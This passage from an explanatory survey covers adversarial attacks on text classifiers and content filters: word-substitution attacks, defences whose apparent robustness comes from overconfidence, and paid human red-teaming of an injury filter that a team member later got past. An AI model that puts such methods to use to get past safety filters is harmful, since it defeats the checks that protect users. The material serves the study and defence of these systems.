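Yoo and Qi also tested a variant, A2T-MLM, which uses the language model BERT to choose replacement words that fit the context. The resulting sentences are fluent, but their meaning may change. For example, "good" could be replaced with "bad" in "the acting was good". If that swap passes the similarity check, adversarial training adds a negative review with a positive label to the training data.

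### What A2T gained

Yoo and Qi attacked 1,000 test texts from each of four collections. Yelp contains reviews of businesses, and SNLI contains pairs of sentences where the classifier must judge whether one follows from the other. The table gives the attack success rate (lower is better) for BERT before and after training with A2T. The last row gives clean accuracy.

| Attack | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes | Yelp | SNLI |
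|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T (used in training) | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
| A2T-MLM | 76.6% → 61.7% | 37.7% → 33.2% | 47.1% → 42.5% | 77.9% → 76.7% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
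| PSO | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |
| *Clean accuracy* | 93.97% → 94.49% | 85.40% → 85.61% | 96.34% → 96.68% | 90.29% → 90.16% |

Training cut A2T's success rate by 37% to 71% and barely changed clean accuracy. It protected well against the other attacks on IMDB but only weakly on the other datasets. On Rotten Tomatoes and SNLI, most of the other attacks still succeeded almost as often as before. With 1,000 texts, a change of one or two points could be due to chance.

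Yoo and Qi stress that training helped even against PWWS and PSO, which take their replacements from different dictionaries. The weak result against TextFooler is more surprising, because TextFooler finds synonyms in the same way as A2T. The limits on A2T probably explain this. It may change only two words in a 20-word sentence, and before training it succeeded on 20.9% of the Rotten Tomatoes texts, compared with 91.6% for TextFooler. The perturbation set was therefore much larger in the test than in training, a mismatch that also weakened the defences for speech. People can also rewrite a sentence in ways that no list of synonyms covers.

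Adversarial training helped most on IMDB, perhaps because its reviews are long. They average about 240 words, compared with 20 on Rotten Tomatoes. Long reviews repeat their verdict in many places, so a retrained classifier may have more evidence left when an attacker changes some of the words. However, training helped much less on Yelp, and Yoo and Qi did not test this explanation.

#### Old examples and new attacks

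Yoo and Qi also tested the retrained BERT on adversarial examples that had fooled the original, but these tests overstated its robustness to new attacks. It labelled 94.0% of the old TextFooler examples from IMDB correctly, yet a new TextFooler search succeeded on 66.0% of the reviews. On Yelp, it labelled 87.2% of the old examples correctly, while a new search succeeded slightly more often than before training.

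#### When the replacements change the meaning

Training with A2T-MLM lowered BERT's clean accuracy on all four datasets, by 0.5 to 2.4 points. Yoo and Qi suspect that the language model's suggested words often changed the meaning of the text.

Such suggestions also distort the test. If a swap turns a positive review into a negative one, a classifier that changes its answer is right, but the test counts the new answer as an error. RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, was usually more vulnerable to A2T-MLM than BERT was, although it resisted A2T better. Yoo and Qi think that RoBERTa may have detected more of the changes in meaning.

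### Eight defences compared in 2025

In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) compared eight defences on six text datasets. They attacked every text in each test set, rather than a small sample, and used the validation set where the test labels were not public. The eight defences did not include A2T, and none of them trains on real substituted words. The table gives the accuracy of DeBERTa, another relative of BERT, on Rotten Tomatoes. The TextBugger attack can misspell words as well as replace them.

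| Defence | How it works | No attack | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.7% | 9.9% | 34.2% |
| PGD | Perturbs embeddings | 89.2% | 5.4% | 30.1% |
| FreeLB | Perturbs embeddings | 91.2% | 8.6% | 34.8% |
| TAVAT | Perturbs embeddings | 90.9% | 10.6% | 38.4% |
| Flooding-X | Stops the training loss from falling below a set level | 91.4% | 6.7% | 35.5% |
| Label smoothing | Trains towards a probability below 1 for the correct label | 90.6% | 17.5% | 45.3% |
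| Adversarial label smoothing | A variant of label smoothing | 90.0% | 17.9% | 46.5% |
| TTSO | Divides the classifier's scores by 10 during training | 90.3% | 47.8% | 56.8% |
| TTSO++ | As TTSO, but divides by slightly more when the classifier is unsure | 90.2% | 49.4% | 57.2% |

Perturbing the embeddings gave little protection here, as expected from the distances between words. Across the four classification tasks and four language models, it changed accuracy under attack by between about −5 and about +13 points. It also slowed training. On one collection of film reviews, training took 6.3 times as long with PGD, 4.2 times with TAVAT and 2.6 times with FreeLB, compared with 1.1 or 1.2 times with the other defences.

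TTSO and TTSO++ are far ahead in the table and need almost no extra computation. The difference of one or two points between them may well be chance. Wang and Lin credit the advantage of TTSO++, their own variant, to the way it adapts to each text, but this adaptation is unlikely to matter much. Their formula divides by 10 plus half the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of uncertainty. With two labels, the entropy is at most 0.69, so the divisor stays between 10 and 10.35.

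TTSO gained only about one point on two tests of commonsense reasoning. Its large gains on the other tasks need a closer check, because a method that changes the classifier's confidence can also disrupt the attack used to measure the classifier's robustness.

### How extreme confidence can stop a search

Suppose that a classifier with two labels gives a text a score of 2, meaning that the raw score of the correct label is 2 higher than that of the other label. The probability of the correct label is then

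$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2}}=0.881$$

The attacker replaces one word and the score falls to 1.6, which gives a probability of 0.832. The label is still correct, but the swap lowered the score, so the search keeps it and tries replacing another word to bring the score below zero.

Suppose the developer multiplies every score by 50. No label changes, because every score keeps its sign. But the two scores are now 100 and 80, and their probabilities differ from 1 by only about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ and 2 × 10⁻³⁵. Computers usually store these probabilities with seven or eight digits, so both round to exactly 1. A search guided by probabilities may then discard the swap because it detects no change. The attack fails more often, even though the same word changes would still change the label.

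Dividing the scores by 50 before the search restores the probabilities of 0.881 and 0.832. Any text that makes the divided score negative also fools the original classifier, because dividing by 50 does not change the sign.

A classifier is miscalibrated when its confidence does not match how often it is right, for example when it reports 99.9% confidence but is right 89% of the time. Extreme miscalibration is a form of gradient masking that also affects attacks that don't use gradients. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) showed that it can greatly inflate the measured robustness of text defences.

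#### The rescaling test

A tester does not usually know by how much the scores are too large. Raina and colleagues therefore divide them by an adjustable number T, called the temperature:

$$P(c\mid x;T)=\frac{e^{\,l_c/T}}{\sum_i e^{\,l_i/T}}$$

Here l_c is the raw score of label c. A high temperature brings the probabilities closer together and a low one pushes them apart. Multiplying the scores by 50, as above, is the same as setting T to 0.02. The test has three steps:

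1. Find the temperature that gives the lowest average loss on unaltered validation texts.
2. Run the attack on the classifier with its scores divided by this temperature.
3. Give the resulting texts to the original classifier and measure its accuracy.

In the first experiment, Raina and colleagues lowered the temperature of a DeBERTa classifier trained on Rotten Tomatoes, without retraining it. Its answers stayed the same, but its accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.8% to 54.4%. With the rescaling test, accuracy fell back to 17.8%. On AG News, a collection of news articles, lowering the temperature raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 84.8%.

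They also checked why the search failed. TextFooler and PWWS both start by ranking words by their influence on the classifier's answer. The average correlation between the rankings for the normal and overconfident versions of the classifier was only 0.29 for TextFooler and 0.28 for PWWS, where 1 would mean the same order. With two labels, a larger fall in the score always means a larger fall in probability, so in exact arithmetic the order should hardly change. Rounding is therefore the likely cause of the difference.

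Very low confidence can have a similar, smaller effect. When every probability was close to 50%, accuracy under DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words, rose from 20.1% to 32.2%. The rescaling test did not expose this because its automatic search did not find a suitable temperature. Raina and colleagues then searched directly for the temperature at which the attack worked best, and accuracy fell to 22.0%. The direct search takes much longer, so they recommend the simpler test as a minimum.

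Rescaling needs the raw scores, or probabilities with enough digits to recover them. A developer always has these, but an outside attacker may see only rounded probabilities, so overconfidence can slow down some real attackers. It is still a poor defence, because an attacker can use other methods, such as generating examples on a different classifier.

### Which gains survive the test

Developers can also create overconfident classifiers by accident. Raina and colleagues traced the problem to gradient normalisation, which rescales the gradient to the same length at every training update. Ordinary training takes smaller steps as the loss approaches zero, but training with normalisation keeps taking large ones, which probably drives the scores further apart. The table gives accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes under two attacks, each with and without the rescaling test. DDi-AT is a version of PGD training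 that combines several adversarial examples of each text and normalises the gradient.

| Training | TextFooler | TextFooler, rescaled | DeepWordBug | DeepWordBug, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.8% | 17.8% | 20.1% | 20.1% |
| *With gradient normalisation* | | | | |
| Ordinary | 47.2% | 18.8% | 59.1% | 21.1% |
| DDi-AT | 56.5% | 18.4% | 66.7% | 22.9% |
| PGD on embeddings | 58.0% | 17.7% | 67.0% | 25.7% |
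| *Without gradient normalisation* | | | | |
| PGD on embeddings | 19.9% | 19.9% | 26.1% | 26.1% |
| FreeLB on embeddings | 19.5% | 19.5% | 24.5% | 24.5% |
| ASCC | 15.1% | 15.1% | 26.8% | 26.8% |
| Texts altered by DeepWordBug | 22.4% | 22.4% | 37.4% | 37.5% |

The huge gains with gradient normalisation almost disappear, while the much smaller gains without it remain unchanged. Training on real texts altered by DeepWordBug gained 17 points against that attack and about five against TextFooler. Perturbing the embeddings gained four to seven points against DeepWordBug and at most two against TextFooler, and ASCC made the classifier slightly easier to fool with TextFooler. Robustness in the embeddings therefore carries over only slightly to real changes in the text.

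The gains also depend on the data. PGD training without normalisation raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 45.9% on AG News but made no clear difference on a collection of emotional tweets.

A more thorough search during training made DDi-AT more robust and its results less misleading. With three search steps, its accuracy under PWWS fell from 61.1% in the ordinary test to 23.1% in the rescaling test. With seven steps, it fell from 40.1% to 31.2%, so the seven-step version was more robust despite scoring lower in the ordinary test.

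#### A2T

Raina and colleagues did not test A2T, and Yoo and Qi's results predate the rescaling test. The 94.0% accuracy on old TextFooler examples cannot come from a failed search, because the search ran on the original classifier, but retraining alone can make old examples fail. DDi-AT correctly labelled 52.5% of the TextFooler examples that Raina and colleagues generated on the ordinary classifier, although it was hardly more robust than that classifier. A2T's gains are probably mostly real, since Yoo and Qi mention no gradient normalisation, but rerunning the attacks with rescaled scores would settle the question.

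#### Training at a high temperature

TTSO, which produced the best results in the 2025 comparison, also comes from Raina and colleagues. They divide the classifier's scores by a high temperature during training, so the classifier has to spread them further apart to reach the same loss. They hoped this would make the label harder to change, not just the probabilities harder to read.

But it also makes the classifier overconfident if the developer later uses it at the normal temperature of 1. To reach a probability of 97% at a temperature of 10, the scores of two labels must differ by about 35. At a temperature of 1, that difference gives a probability that rounds to exactly 1, as in the example above.

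Raina and colleagues therefore applied the rescaling test to their own method. They trained DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes at a temperature of 200, with gradient normalisation in both rows:

| Training temperature | No attack | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.6% | 32.4% | 18.8% | 21.4% | 21.1% |
| 200 | 87.6% | 35.8% | 26.8% | 31.5% | 35.2% |

The method gained 3 to 14 points and lost one point of clean accuracy. These gains could shrink, because Raina and colleagues used only the simpler version of the test here, and that version had missed the effect of very low confidence.

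Wang and Lin report no rescaling before their attacks. They measured a 38-point gain against TextFooler on the same collection, compared with eight points in the table above. The two experiments used different training temperatures and DeBERTa versions, so they are not directly comparable, but the difference suggests that much of the 38-point gain would disappear if the scores were rescaled.

The number of queries also fits a disrupted search. On another collection of film reviews, TextBugger queried a TTSO-trained BERT 96 times on average, and 51% of the answers stayed correct. It queried a RoBERTa trained with adversarial label smoothing only 49 times, and 53% stayed correct. The results for label smoothing are less suspect because it trains the classifier towards probabilities below 1, which keeps the scores from growing without limit.

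Adding high-temperature training to training on texts altered by DeepWordBug raised accuracy by another two to five points against the three attacks that replace words. Accuracy against DeepWordBug itself fell slightly, from 37.4% to 36.4%.

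## Text filters tested by people, and the effect of model size

Word-substitution attacks follow rules about which words may change, but a person trying to get past a text filter can write anything, so developers have no perturbation set to search during training. They have to pay people to look for failures and pay others to check that each text has the label the attacker claims.

### A filter for descriptions of injury

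In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a filter for a story generator that reads three sentences of fan fiction and writes a fourth. The filter estimates the probability that the new sentence introduces an injury and blocks the sentence if that probability is above a threshold. Injuries counted if they were at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, as did illness and death. The task was a stand-in for situations where a single failure could be catastrophic, so rare failures mattered more than average accuracy.

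The filter was a DeBERTa model with 304 million parameters, first trained on 166,210 labelled examples. Ziegler and colleagues then collected failures in three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote examples by hand. They could submit one if they believed it described an injury and the filter gave it a score below 5%. This produced 1,492 training examples.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased these examples, and the team kept the paraphrases that the filter let through. This added 12,514.
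3. Contractors edited texts with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score. This added 4,904.

After each round, they trained a new filter on all the data collected so far. They removed an equal number of original examples each time, so that any gain would come from the kind of data, not the amount.

Other people labelled every example and found an injury in only 46% of the handwritten examples, 21% of the paraphrases and 62% of the edited texts. Without these checks, the filter would have been trained on many wrong labels.

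#### How long people needed to find a failure

Ziegler and colleagues measured robustness by how long contractors took on average to find a failure. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Original filter | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Retraining roughly doubled the time. To see what this means for a persistent attacker, suppose that failures turn up at a constant average rate, one every m minutes. The chance of finding none in t minutes is then

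$$e^{-t/m}$$

An attacker who uses the tool for an hour would succeed at least once about 99% of the time against the original filter and 90% of the time against the retrained one.

The retrained filter resisted most of the examples that contractors had made against earlier versions. The new examples that fooled it also fooled the earlier versions nearly as often, so its remaining weaknesses mostly predated the retraining.

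The filter was already very reliable on ordinary text because it blocked anything with a score above about 0.2%, a threshold so strict that it also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. In a test with 2,447 injuries among 100,033 examples, it missed two injuries before adversarial training and two afterwards. Adversarial training therefore did not visibly make the filter less reliable, but this test could hardly have shown a benefit, since even a perfect filter would have caught only two more injuries.

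#### The team's later assessment

The team later judged that the project had fallen well short of its aim and that their first announcement had been too positive. After publication, one member took about 40 minutes with the tool to write an explicit description of a fatal injury that the filter scored at only 0.10%.

They gave several possible reasons. They had told contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text. This led to borderline cases, so the training data contained few severe injuries that the filter missed. They had also updated the filter only once while collecting the edited texts, so contractors could keep using the same tricks. They suspected that much of the gain came from the filter recognising typical signs of their own attack method rather than getting better at recognising injuries.

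A follow-up check fits this suspicion. With the threshold at 50%, the filter classified more than 99% of the edited texts in the validation set as harmless, although most of them described injuries. It had evidently not learned to recognise these injuries with any confidence, but it had learned enough to lift some scores above the strict threshold of 0.2%.

### Generating imitations of human attacks

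Paying people to find failures is expensive, so Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023), in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, trained a language model to write similar attacks. They compared two methods, direct imitation and ICE. Direct imitation trains the model on human attacks and their correct labels, then uses it to write new attacks. ICE adds a small classifier that steers each new word towards a text with the intended label. In practice, ICE mostly recombines phrases from existing attacks.

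The main test used ANLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The classifier must judge whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. People wrote the second sentences over three rounds to fool increasingly robust models. Sinha and colleagues trained BERT on the first round, with or without added imitations, and tested it on all three rounds. The table gives accuracy averaged over three runs.

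| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human attacks from round 1 | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| The same, plus TextFooler examples | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| The same, plus direct imitations | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| The same, plus ICE imitations | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

Training on the human attacks alone gave BERT little protection against later rounds. Training on those from round 1 lowered its error rate on round 2 from 73% to 67% but left it at 71% on round 3. Adding the human attacks from round 2 lowered this to 62%.

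Imitations improved accuracy on both later rounds by 7 to 11 points, far more than the variation between runs. However, even 43.4% is low, because guessing among three labels would be right about a third of the time. The TextFooler examples lowered accuracy on the first two rounds.

Wrong labels do not explain the difference. Sinha and colleagues checked 100 examples of each kind and found correct labels on 51% of the TextFooler examples, 78% of the ICE imitations and only 39% of the direct imitations. The direct imitations still helped, a result the researchers call surprising. One possible reason is that the same collection method encourages similar habits among attackers in each round, such as typical wording for a contradiction. A classifier could learn these habits even from imitations with many wrong labels, but it might then do worse against attackers with other habits.

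The results for English hate speech were weaker. They were measured by AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random hateful text higher than a random harmless one. ICE raised AUC from 0.76 to 0.83 on the round it imitated, but only from 0.78 to 0.80 and from 0.77 to 0.79 on the next two rounds. The later gains are about the size of the standard error, so they could be due to chance.

The benefit of direct imitation also depends on the number of human examples. With about 1,000 examples, accuracy on both later ANLI rounds rose by at least four points, although accuracy on the first round fell slightly. With 200 or fewer, the gains on the later rounds disappeared.

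Sinha and colleagues did not ask people to attack the retrained classifiers. The later rounds consist of old examples written against other models, so they may overstate robustness for the same reason old examples did with A2T. Training on imitations also lowered BERT's accuracy on the ordinary sentence pairs it was first trained on.

### Four rounds of German hate speech

Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, did run new human attacks after retraining. They started with a German classifier of about 335 million parameters, trained on existing collections of online comments. In each of four rounds, annotators looked for texts that fooled the current classifier, and the team added these texts to the training data and retrained it. The method changed each time:

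1. Annotators wrote whatever they liked.
2. They checked machine translations of English adversarial examples that had fooled the classifier, and could write their own variations.
3. They checked newspaper sentences that the classifier had flagged as hate speech, nearly all of them wrongly.
4. They edited difficult examples from earlier rounds just enough to reverse the correct label.

The final collection has 10,996 examples, of which 42.4% are hate speech. Annotators disagreed about some of them, such as texts that quoted hate speech without showing whether the author approved of it. An expert settled these cases, and the team tightened its definitions after the first round.

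Freely written texts give the best comparison between rounds. They fooled the classifier 41.3% of the time in the first round, 34.5% in the second and 31.3% in the fourth, so it became harder to fool as training went on. The first round had more than 2,000 such texts, but the second and fourth had only about 140 and 160. The drop between the first two rounds could therefore be due to chance, though the larger drop by the fourth probably isn't. By the later rounds, the annotators had also gained experience and seen other people's examples, which may have made them better attackers and hidden part of the classifier's improvement.

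The classifier's macro F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels) rose from 0.623 to 0.822 on the held-out part of the collection, which came from the same annotators and methods as the training data. The score rose by a similar amount on HateCheck, a separate set of short test sentences that is a better check of whether the classifier generalises. It fell slightly on ordinary online comments.

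#### What each round taught the classifier

HateCheck groups its sentences by type, so we can see which types the gains came from. To compare rounds fairly, Goldzycher and colleagues added 800 examples from one round at a time to the original training data. The table gives accuracy for two of the rounds and for the full collection.

| Type of sentence | Original | 800 from round 2 | 800 from round 3 | All four rounds |
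|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a protected group | 35.7% | 4.3% | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Implicit insult to a protected group | 74.5% | 97.9% | 43.5% | 90.4% |
| Direct threat | 93.6% | 99.3% | 66.5% | 93.6% |
| Hate speech with swapped letters | 96.4% | 100.0% | 77.1% | 82.1% |
| All of HateCheck | 76.8% | 78.0% | 74.7% | 89.0% |

The original classifier labelled most neutral sentences about protected groups as hateful, apparently because it responded to the name of the group. Training on round 2 made this worse, because about three quarters of its examples are hate speech. Round 3 contains almost no hate speech, and training on it had the opposite effect, with the classifier missing a third of direct threats. Both rounds consist of examples that the classifier really got wrong, with checked labels, but each mostly changed how readily it applied the hate speech label. The deepfake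 detector had shifted in a similar way after retraining.

Mixing the rounds avoided much of this. With 800 examples drawn from all four, accuracy on HateCheck rose to 86.6%, against at most 79.6% for any single round. This suggests that a developer with a limited budget should collect examples of several kinds of failure and keep the labels balanced. But even the full collection made the classifier worse at recognising hate speech with swapped letters, a simple way to get past a filter.

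### Are larger models harder to fool?

The filters above are small by current standards. Ziegler and colleagues expected a larger model to make far fewer mistakes but to leave the problem essentially the same. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of size directly in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, using two model families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion to 14 billion).

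Howe and colleagues trained each model as a classifier on 20,000 examples per task. The tasks included detecting spam, judging film reviews from IMDB and deciding which of two answers was less harmful. Automated attacks added a short string of characters to the text, usually at the end. One attack chose the string at random, while two stronger ones searched for an effective one. The researchers counted only texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so that a large model would not look more robust just because it made fewer ordinary mistakes.

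Without adversarial training, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On IMDB, the strongest attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference on a simple task that compares the lengths of two words. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and the harmlessness task, but not on spam.

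#### Adversarial training at different sizes

Howe and colleagues then ran many rounds of adversarial training. Each round added 200 newly attacked texts to a pool, and the model trained on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved.

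Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and so fewer attacked examples, to reach a given level of robustness. However, each round took more computation, and the total was also higher. This trade-off may favour large models when people have to find the failures, because their examples are expensive, but Howe and colleagues tested only automated attacks.

Size mattered more when the test attack differed from the one used in training:

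| Attack used in training | Attack used in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strong search, string at the end | The same, with a longer search | Protection held at all sizes |
| Strong search, string at the end | A weaker search, string at the end | Protection carried over at all sizes |
| Random string at the end | Strong search, string at the end | Small models gained some protection, large ones little |
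| Strong search, string at the end | String 90% of the way through the text | Large models kept most of their protection, small ones much less |
| Strong search, string at the end | String at the start | No model was reliably protected |

The last two rows are the most relevant to human attackers, who can change any part of a text. Larger models did better when the attack differed slightly from those in training, but all the models failed when the string was moved to the start. Someone who rewrites the whole message makes a much bigger change than that. The result for the string at the start is less certain than the others because Howe and colleagues ran that test only once per model, as it took a lot of compute.

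#### Computation for attack and defence

A search can always run for longer, so Howe and colleagues also asked how much computation each side needs. For Pythia on spam, they measured how much an attacker must spend to succeed 2% of the time as the defender spends more on adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the results for each model size lie roughly on a straight line, which corresponds to

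$$A = c\,D^{\,s}$$

A is the attacker's computation, D is the defender's, and c and s are constants for a given model size. If s were 1, the attacker would have to double their computation whenever the defender doubled theirs. Howe and colleagues found that s was below 1 at every model size. For example, if s were 0.5, a defender who used 16 times as much computation would force the attacker to use only 4 times as much. The defender was at a greater disadvantage when the attack differed from the one used in training.

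At every level of adversarial training, the attacker needed more computation against larger models. Howe and colleagues conclude that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if both models and adversarial training keep growing. This conclusion extends a trend beyond the model sizes they tested and is based on measurements from one kind of attack.

How much a larger model protects a filter depends on who supplies the compute. An attacker who runs the model must do so many times, and each run takes more compute when the model is larger. Larger Pythia models also took more search steps to fool, but Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took similar numbers, so the extra protection of the larger Qwen2.5 models came mainly from the compute needed for each step. An attacker who sends queries to someone else's filter does not supply that compute directly, so a limit on the number of queries may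 matter more against that attacker than the size of the model.

The defender trains the filter once, while the attacker in these experiments had to search again for every text. But this comparison leaves out the compute needed to run a larger filter on every message, which for a busy service could far exceed the compute used for adversarial training.

Training examples that take less computation to find could also change the balance between attack and defence. Howe and colleagues suggest searching for them among the numbers inside the model, but in tests by Raina and colleagues, the protection from such training carried over only weakly to real text.

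## Which features a classifier uses after adversarial training

Robust accuracy measures how often a classifier still gives the correct label under attack, but not which features it used. A classifier may withstand an attack because it no longer uses the feature that the attacker changes, or because it still uses the feature but the attacker can't alter it enough to change the label. Telling these cases apart requires separately measuring how much the classifier relies on the feature, which the dementia study did not do for pauses after retraining.

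### When training should keep the attacked feature

Adversarial training need not remove every feature an attacker can change. Suppose a feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and the attacker can move it by up to 0.4. At worst, the averages become 0.6 and −0.6. The feature still points to the correct label, so the classifier should keep using it. If the attacker can move it by up to 1.2, the averages can become −0.2 and 0.2, and the feature becomes misleading.

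The linear formula from the first section gives the same answer. If the feature has weight w and an input sits exactly at its class average, the worst-case margin is

$$w-\varepsilon\,|w|$$

With a perturbation budget of 0.4, the worst-case margin is 0.6w for a positive weight w, so a larger weight gives a larger margin. With a budget of 1.2, the margin is −0.2w for a positive weight and −2.2|w| for a negative one. Both are negative, so the best weight is zero and adversarial training should remove the feature.

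Real inputs vary around their class average. The table assumes a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a classifier that uses only the sign of this feature.

| Budget | Class averages at worst | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and −1 | 97.7% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 and −0.6 | 88.5% |
| 1.2 | −0.2 and 0.2 | 34.5% |

At a budget of 0.4, the attack lowers accuracy by nine points, but no other way of using the feature would do better. At 1.2, a classifier that always gave the same label would be right 50% of the time, more often than this one.

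Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define this distinction formally. A feature f is any function that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With labels y of +1 and −1, its usefulness and its robust usefulness are

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in S}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]$$

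A feature with positive usefulness is robust if its robust usefulness is also positive, and useful but non-robust if its robust usefulness is negative. In the example, ignoring the scaling, the feature's usefulness is 1. Its robust usefulness is 0.6 under one budget and −0.2 under the other, so it is robust under the first budget and non-robust under the second.

### Why robustness can cost accuracy

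*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a case where a classifier has to choose between the two kinds of feature. The correct label is either +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the correct label 95% of the time and the opposite label otherwise. Each of the many weak features is only slightly more likely to point to the correct label than to the wrong one.

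Suppose a classifier has one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, each with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.04 for one class and −0.04 for the other. Each weak feature alone gives the correct label 51.6% of the time, but their average does so more than 99.99% of the time, so ordinary training produces a classifier that relies on them. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.08 can reverse all their averages, which makes this classifier wrong almost every time. The attack hardly changes the strong feature, and adversarial training produces a classifier that relies on it and is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

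No classifier can avoid this trade-off on such data. Take 1,000 inputs, of which the strong feature gets 50 wrong. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes at most 10 mistakes, so it labels at least 40 of the 50 correctly by following the weak features instead. But the attacker can make the other 950 inputs look just like those 50, with the weak features contradicting the strong one. The classifier then follows the weak features at least 80% of the time and gets at most 190 of the 1,000 right. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p and the clean error rate is at most d, then

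$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,d$$

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in a linear classifier of handwritten digits. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label, while adversarial training gave them none. Ordinary training on only the strongly related pixels also produced a robust classifier.

The conflict between accuracy and robustness depends on the data. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar problem where a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds one that is accurate but not robust. When training examples are scarce, adversarial training can even raise clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues observed this most clearly on digits. The benefit shrank as they added data, and eventually adversarial training gave lower clean accuracy than ordinary training.

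### Non-robust features in real images

To test whether real images contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images that look mislabelled:

1. They trained an ordinary network on a standard image collection.
2. They changed each training image slightly until this network gave it a chosen wrong label.
3. They replaced the correct label with the wrong one, although a person would still see the original object.
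4. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

On CIFAR-10, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy when the wrong labels were chosen at random, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes and 95.3% for training on the original data. In a second version, each class always received the same wrong label, so every dog might be labelled "cat". A network that had learned the visible shapes would then call dogs cats in the test. The network trained on this version still reached 43.7%, so it must have learned something useful from the tiny changes.

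Not every adversarial example uses such features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge an experiment in which Nakkiran made adversarial examples that fooled one network but not others trained in the same way. New networks trained on these examples learned nothing useful. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated Nakkiran's experiment and the one by Ilyas and colleagues. Networks trained on ordinary adversarial examples with random labels reached 62.0% accuracy, while those trained on examples designed not to fool other networks reached only 11.3%.

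Ilyas and colleagues also built the opposite kind of dataset, with images that mainly contain the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these images produced some robustness. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, however, the network kept only 2.0% accuracy at a budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained one. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) took such a gap as a sign that robust features alone don't make a model robust. Crawford and colleagues instead found that the network had gone back to using non-robust features, because there are several ways to classify the same images. Removing a feature from the training data therefore doesn't guarantee that a classifier will stop using similar ones.

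### How much an attacker must change

Crawford and colleagues also measured whether an attack changes features that are useful in general or only exploits a weakness of one network. They trained four more networks in the same way as the target, from different random starting points. If an altered image also changes the answers of these networks, it has probably changed features that they all use. The measure is

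$$\frac{\mathrm{JS}\big(\bar f(x),\,\bar f(x')\big)}{\rho}$$

Here f̄ is the average output of the four networks, x is the original image and x′ is the altered one. JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares two sets of probabilities, and ρ is its average value for pairs of real images from the two classes. A result near 1 means that the attack changed the other networks' output about as much as real images from the two classes differ on average, and a result near 0 means that it hardly changed their output.

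The table gives results for an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the share of successful attacks with a result below 0.1. A result that low suggests that the attack changed little except that one network's answer.

| Budget | Robust accuracy | Attacks that hardly affected the other networks |
|---|---|---|
| 5/255 | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | 14.2% | 24.5% |
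| 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

At the largest budget, almost every attack succeeds by changing features that the networks share. An attacker can therefore still change the features learned in adversarial training, but needs larger pixel changes to do so. On average, an attacker had to change pixels by up to 0.051 on a scale from 0 to 1 to alter these features enough, compared with 0.013 after ordinary training. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the figure rose from 0.021 to 0.045. This fits the class-average argument, in which a feature remains useful until the attacker's budget is large enough to reverse it.

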